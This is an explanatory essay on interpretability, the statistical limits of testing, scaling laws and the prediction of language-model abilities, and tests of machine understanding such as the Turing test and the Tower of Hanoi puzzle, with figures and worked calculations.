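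The team was also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the doctors about it. They thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients.

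Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same treatment as those in the training set. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 25 per cent die if they stay at home. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent will be accurate for the test patients. If a hospital then relies on the model to send asthmatics home, 25 per cent of them will die, because the model's estimate holds only while asthmatics get intensive care.

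Nobody came to harm, because the team decided against using the network. They never saw a link between asthma and lower risk inside it, but assumed it had learned whatever the weaker program had. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about, so they chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but someone could fix it by changing a single weight.

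Caruana and colleagues later found that the worry was justified. They went back to data on 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of model, in which the risk score is a sum of separate contributions:

score = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Each f<sub>j</sub> is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f<sub>ij</sub> covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw one that is wrong. The model learned the asthma pattern too. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for the same reason, which the rule-learning program had not reported. According to Caruana, the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks, so in this case the hospital could have used a model it could read without losing accuracy.

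The case gives limited support for explanation, though. A readable rule helped only because people already knew that asthma is dangerous, and readers would probably have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible. Caruana also points out that an insurer who wants to forecast costs should use the asthma pattern, since asthmatics will go on getting good care. Whether the model is right depends on how people use its answers. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice for some patients could have tested that directly, but running one without checking the advice first would have been unethical.

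### What a clean record proves

Even when the tests ask the right question, they support less than people tend to assume. Suppose a system gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. If its real failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability at 5 per cent:

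(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.001

We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If it were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because with n clean trials the limit is about 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent allows a million failures in a billion uses. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users reaches a billion uses in less than nine days if each user asks one question a week. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out that, for this reason, testing is not a practical way to show that flight software meets the usual safety standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The tests would take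 a single computer about 340,000 years.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later uses and that the testers notice every failure. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that never came up in testing, and the system fails on all of them. It then fails ten times as often as the supposed limit, despite a perfect test record. This can happen when a product reaches a new country, or when someone starts searching for inputs that make it fail. Aspirin has been the same molecule since 1897, but developers replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking a record applies only to the version that produced it.

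### Reliability or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI systems mainly by careful tests of whether they work. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. They have also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing explanation, such as bloodletting. Insisting on explanations could therefore deprive patients of accurate diagnoses and give doctors false confidence. But London wanted strict limits on use, so that a system validated for one task would not be used for another.

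Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had given a more general defence in 2018, for computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. They held that we can be justified in trusting a result if the process behind it is reliable. They said people can judge reliability by checking the program against its specification and known results, testing whether the output survives small changes in the assumptions, looking at the record of similar methods, and asking experts. Together these checks provide much more evidence than a test score, but comparison with known results would have favoured the pneumonia network, and it was experts who raised the alarm about it.

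We also rely on people who can't explain their judgments. *Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964) quotes Selfridge and Neisser's observation that people often don't know the basis on which they classify things. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. But we have a lot of experience with how doctors fail, and a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while a model's is repeated in every copy.

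The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side in a 2019 paper, arguing that people should stop explaining black box models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She objected partly to the popular compromise of using a second program to explain an opaque model's answers. If the explanations always matched what the model did, the second program could replace the model. Otherwise, some explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In criminal justice, a few short rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings were secret.

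Her argument is convincing for decisions like these. The pneumonia data had only 46 features per patient, and a readable model did as well as any other, so it is hard to see what would justify using an opaque one. But nobody has a readable model that writes programs or summarises medical notes as well as a language model does, so following her rule for those tasks would mean giving up the better model. Researchers can now identify some of what goes on inside language models, but not enough to certify one as safe for a particular use.

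When nobody can explain how a system works, the case for using it has to rest on its reliability. That case is good when a programmer runs code a model has written, because mistakes tend to show up and can be fixed. It is much weaker when a system is used to decide who gets treatment, because its decisions change the conditions under which people tested it, and nobody finds out how the patients refused treatment would have done with it.

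Developers have been frank about how little they can explain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that their alarm is justified. He hoped that by 2027 methods for looking inside models would reliably detect most of their problems. Anthropic and its competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a larger model's training loss, but the forecast doesn't explain how the model works.

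The law has also mostly allowed systems to be used before anyone can explain them. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Companies with the most capable models must also look for serious risks, partly by trying to make the models misbehave, and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a developer to explain how a model reaches its answers before releasing it.

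The AI Act goes further for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. An organisation might be able to give that explanation without knowing what the weights inside the system do. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

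## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do, 2020 to 2026

Training a large language model takes months and costs so much that developers can rarely afford to do it twice at the same size. They therefore train many small models first and use the results to predict how the large one will perform. They can often predict its training loss closely, but they have had much less success predicting its abilities. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether this difficulty comes from the models themselves or from how people score them.

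### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past models, that relates loss to model size, the amount of training text and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in each of these, meaning that every doubling of the quantity cuts loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. Details such as the width and depth of the network hardly mattered.

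These results encouraged developers to build bigger models. Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing power.

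They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Developers normally reduce it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had come down. Those losses were higher than they would have been in a run planned to end at that point, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights.

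Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

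To test their advice, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher, an earlier model that used about as much computing power, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

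The formula also implies that each doubling of a model's size or training text lowers its loss by less than the one before. Doubling Chinchilla's size would lower its loss by about 0.018, and doubling its training text by about 0.029.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the constants did not fit them well. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Chinchilla's loss comes out at 1.97 with these constants, so for this model the correction is small. It makes more difference to advice about larger ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best number of tokens per weight changes with computing power C:

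D/N ∝ C<sup>(α − β)/(α + β)</sup>

With the original constants, the best ratio of training tokens to weights nearly doubles when computing power grows a thousandfold, whereas with the new constants it falls by about a sixth. The second result is closer to the original team's conclusion that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight that developers took from the paper.

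A formula fitted to small models may not hold for large ones. In a test reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes how the company's researchers very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, using a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

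OpenAI's researchers also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs that pass a set of tests, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They sorted the problems by difficulty and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This method has an important limitation for predicting new abilities. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers could use only problems that each of the small models solved at least once in many attempts. They also left the 15 hardest problems out of the groups. They were therefore predicting how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally.

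The same report describes a failure of extrapolation. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the winners was "hindsight neglect", which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a person might accept a 90 per cent chance of losing 900 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of winning 5 dollars, and happen to win. The bet was bad because it loses 809.50 dollars on average. But the prompt first gives the model several examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so the model may wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result.

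Larger models made this mistake more often, up to and including GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then got nearly every question right, although extrapolating from the earlier models would have suggested that it would do worst. One plausible explanation is that learning the wrong rule from examples takes some skill, and working out the real question takes more. But people offered such explanations after seeing a large model succeed.

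### Why the loss does not determine the abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A small model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.1, and a larger one gives them 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but the average loss falls by only

2.2/10,000 = 0.00022

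That is about an eightieth of the improvement from doubling Chinchilla's size. A model could learn arithmetic without a noticeable change in its loss curve. Two models with equal loss can also have different strengths. For example, one might be better at predicting code and the other at predicting French.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

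One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected this was because it reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance even though it also reads only from left to right, so the design did not make the task impossible.

People also use "emergent" for an ability the model wasn't specifically trained for, such as translation in a model trained only to predict text. Millière and Buckner infer from such abilities that nobody can reliably list what a model will be able to do before training it. Anna Rogers objects that researchers can often trace an ability back to something in the training text. That makes these abilities less mysterious, but finding the source afterwards is much easier than predicting the ability, because the training text contains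 examples of nearly everything people write about and a given model learns only some of it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities were a product of how researchers scored the models. Suppose that an answer consists of five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the answer right with probability p<sup>5</sup>:

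| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

If only fully correct answers count, a model's score will stay near zero and then rise suddenly, even if its accuracy for each token rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option in a multiple-choice question above all the others. Using similar all-or-nothing scores, they also made abilities that nobody had thought emergent seem to appear suddenly in image networks.

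A jump in test scores therefore need not come from a sudden change inside the model. The jump can still matter, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all. The UK AI Security Institute reported such a jump in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access.

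Such an attack requires many steps in a row. If it took 30 steps and every one had to succeed, a model that managed each step 80 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 800 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it would succeed in 74 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in 97 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement at each step can take a system from almost never succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

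A smooth curve is useful for prediction only if someone can say in advance where it will go. A small error in estimating accuracy per step can produce a large error in predicting success on a whole task. A forecaster who expects 90 per cent accuracy per step predicts that a 30-step task will succeed 4 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 95 per cent, the task succeeds 21 per cent of the time, about five times as often as predicted.

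Multiple-choice questions have a further problem, which Schaeffer and others described in 2024. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.12, it scores zero. A larger model that gives the right option 0.15 will be marked correct if it gives the wrong one 0.14, but not if it gives it 0.16. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which cannot be worked out from the average loss.

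The argument about scoring does not explain hindsight neglect either. The smaller models did steadily worse on that task as their size increased, and no reasonable choice of score would have made GPT-4's success predictable from their results.

### Attempts to do better

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss rather than their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and found that models with equal loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On MMLU and on school mathematics problems, all the models scored at chance level until their loss fell below about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when the team used scores that change gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

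A known threshold is useful to someone who can forecast loss. But the team found this one by training models past it, and it applies only to their training text and their way of dividing text into tokens. No one knows the loss at which a model will first do something no model has done.

Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict whether a model slightly larger than any available would have a particular ability. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task itself. The ability then appeared in smaller models than usual, and in smaller ones still when they used more examples. They used the size of this shift to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. This gives real advance warning, but over a much smaller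 gap than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which covered a 10,000-fold difference in computing power.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks, because some of the errors cancel out. In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks from experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power. They had chosen tasks on which a smaller model already did clearly better than chance.

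Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho made no such selection when they reviewed existing results in 2025. They found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 39 per cent of tasks. On the others it got worse with scale, jumped, went up and down, or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could change the trend completely. The models were small by current standards, and some of the irregular tasks might look more orderly with larger ones, but a developer deciding whether to train a larger model must rely on results from smaller ones.

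### Abilities that appear after release

Even a finished model can have abilities that its developers missed, because its results depend on how people prompt it. PaLM solved about 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt included eight examples with only their answers. When Wei and colleagues wrote out the reasoning in the examples, it solved 57 per cent. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 no examples, but raised its score on another set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 per cent by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

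The weights were the same in both conditions. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but if it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when it produces the next token. This lets it spread a long calculation over many steps. People had been using GPT-3 for about two years before this method became widely known.

Tools can improve a model's results without changing the model itself. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in published software, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3 per cent when it received some relevant files and had to answer at once. When researchers at Princeton gave it commands for searching, editing and running the code, it fixed 12.5 per cent. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that the first stage of training gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding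 software lets it apply the knowledge.

Simply repeating a test can also reveal an ability. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will probably fail every time in a test of ten attempts, but it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If a computer can check the answers, one success may be all the user needs.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues compared such techniques with additional training. Most of the techniques they studied improved results on the relevant tests more than training with five times as much computation would have, and usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Predicting what a model will be able to do therefore depends partly on predicting what methods people will invent for using it.

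The biggest change of this kind came from training models to reason at length. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results, to improve its reasoning. On a difficult American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent. Very little of this improvement appears in the loss from the first stage of training, or pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the leaders of the 2020 study, used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

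| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost identical losses have scores up to 22 points apart, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. He thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

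### The loss figures of 2026

OpenAI had kept most of its loss figures secret until November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training text. A loss L corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−L</sup> for the token that actually comes next, which makes the figures easier to picture:

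| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

An increase in the typical probability from 37 to 47 per cent seems small compared with the difference between a chatbot that converses well and a system that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50 per cent, but he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023 and was confident in 2026 that lower losses would bring new abilities,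 but it could not name them.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models over time, leaving the company's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

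Extending the steeper line is risky because the chart plots loss against date, while a scaling law relates loss to model size, amount of text and computing power. During part of the slow period, OpenAI was not scaling up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports an estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and training models to reason was a cheaper way to improve them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart.

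In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to AI systems doing the research, though it says they contributed to the design of its latest models. If this is right, some of the steep fall came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once. The ordinary research and the contribution from AI could continue, but we cannot tell from 13 points on a chart how large each part is.

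The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart does not correct for this. If a new method joins two tokens with losses of 0.5 each into one, the loss per token becomes 1.0 even though the model predicts the text equally well. Such a change could make the decline up to 2025 look slower than it was, but it could not produce the steep fall among later models that all use the new method. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

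### An index of capabilities and its changing trend

Researchers who want to forecast abilities directly need a scale that lasts. According to the research group Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a technique from educational testing, which allows comparisons between students who sat different examinations. Each model m has a capability C<sub>m</sub>, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D<sub>b</sub> and a slope k<sub>b</sub>:

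expected score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−k<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

A program finds the values for capability, difficulty and slope that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. With a slope of 0.2, the expected score is 88 per cent for a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 12 per cent for a model 10 points below it.

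According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90 per cent. It seems more certain that progress sped up than exactly when it did. A line fitted to the scores of models from 2022 and 2023 would have badly underestimated those of models from 2025.

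However, Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The group suggests this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. If so, the overall trend is faster partly because models improved most on the kinds of task they were trained on, which make up many benchmarks.

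The newer trend may also have broken. Starting from o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024, a rise of 14 points a year gives about 167 in November 2026. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, a score of 174. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.

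The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that explanation. The published scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while those of Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one such change, possibly caused by large-scale training in reasoning that came later at Anthropic.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A single improvement in training method would put Anthropic on a new straight line, whereas research that speeds up as the models get better would keep bending the line upwards. Results from a few more models should help to show which explanation is right. However, a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the statistical model, so how straight the line looks depends partly on how Epoch constructed the scale. Even a correct forecast of the score could be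 used to predict results only on benchmarks whose difficulty Epoch has already estimated, and not whether the next model can do something that nobody has thought to test.

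## Testing behaviour for understanding, 2023 to 2026

Someone can predict a test score correctly without knowing what it means. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of tests that psychologists use to study how people keep track of what others believe. According to Keller and Eisenmann, it did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people on irony. But the tests came from published studies that were probably in its training text, so it might have reproduced answers from that text. It could also have got the same score by using a shallow pattern, such as the right answer usually being the place where someone first put the object, or by working out what each character believed. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because an unclear question or too little room to answer can make a capable system fail.

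Writing new questions is the simplest way to test whether a model is recalling memorised answers. For Michal Kosinski's study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. It scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task in a new set by Zhuang Chen and colleagues. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of GPT-4's success, though it may have raised the scores on older tests.

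Researchers test whether a model relies on a shallow regularity by altering a familiar question so that the regularity gives the wrong answer, as in the test with the transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". They should also give both versions to people, since the altered one may be harder. They should repeat the test too, since a single answer can be luck or a slip. Many of the best-known experiments lack at least one of these controls.

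### Passing for human

In Turing's imitation game the judges make up their own questions, so a program can't have memorised the answers. Jones and Bergen ran a public version online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Judges mistook GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games and ELIZA, a 1960s program, in 22 per cent. They correctly identified real people as human in only 66 per cent.

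UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the results of a three-party Turing test from 2025. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang.

| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
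|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

Judges still often mistook machines for people in longer conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people and gave them fifteen minutes. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

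GPT-4.5 met Turing's standard of at most 70 per cent correct identifications even without the persona, because judges took it for the human in 36 per cent of games and so were right in 64 per cent. With the persona, they took it for the human in 73 per cent of games. Judges would choose a perfect copy of a person only half the time, so they were noticing a real difference between the machine and the human but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

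Most of the judges made small talk, and they took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. Bergen thinks the test now measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about understanding from the result. A judge who asks about someone's weekend learns that the program uses ordinary words correctly, but hardly tests whether it grasps how anything works. Manner also matters in speech, where a flat voice can give a program away regardless of what it understands. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken test of systems based on older models such as GPT-4o, listeners judged the best system human 37.8 per cent of the time in English, compared with 86.7 per cent for real speakers.

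### Familiar problems with something changed

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models in 2023 on eleven familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was addition in base nine, where nine is written as 10. In that system 27 + 62 = 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Another task used chess problems with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also checked whether the models could follow the new rule in simple cases, such as saying which number comes next. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the normal ones.

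A model that had learned only a general method for addition would do equally well in any base. GPT-4 evidently relied on having seen a great deal of base ten. People rely on this too, and most adults would be slow and careless in base nine. Wu and colleagues expected that people who know the rule would answer correctly with enough time, so the comparison between people and GPT-4 depends on how much time, or how many tokens of working, the model gets.

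In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Several models did worse on the new versions, although the best hardly changed. The team then added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced the weakest model's accuracy by about 65 per cent and GPT-4o's by roughly a third. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell much less.

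Subtracting the small kiwis would make sense if every number in a school problem had to be used. Schoolchildren rely on the same pattern. In 1979 researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. 76 of them calculated an age from the numbers. The pupils presumably knew that goats don't determine anyone's age, but had learned what teachers usually want. The model's mistake could have the same source, so it is better evidence of what the model was doing on that problem than of what it can understand. GSM-Symbolic had no human control group, and the errors it found were made by models from 2024. Later models produce original results in mathematics.

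### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed test of this kind used an old puzzle. A stack of n discs, with the largest at the bottom, has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move the other n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 on top of it again. If T(n) is the number of moves,

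T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't change the procedure, so a researcher can make the puzzle longer without making it harder to understand.

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025). They tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models handled a few discs well, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten. Past a certain difficulty they wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. News reports presented these results as evidence that the models did not reason.

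Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied within days in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions exceeded their output limit. Some models wrote that the pattern was clear and stopped. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution, they wrote a correct one. He also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing task, pairs of people have to cross by boat without certain combinations ever being left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's team had marked the models as failing on these puzzles.

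The second objection is correct, but the first explains only part of the result. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that twelve discs require, but not for the 8,191 that thirteen require. The models had already failed with ten discs. A correct program is also weak evidence, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise.

Small errors account for more of the collapse, because they accumulate over a long series of steps. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. A person reciting the moves aloud would also slip somewhere, and nobody would conclude that they had misunderstood the puzzle. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the version with twenty discs, making all 1,048,575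 moves without an error. Each call to the model made a single move, and several calls voted on which move to make. The experiment shows that the model could make the individual moves and that the collapse came from having to make many in sequence. It does not show that the model could plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

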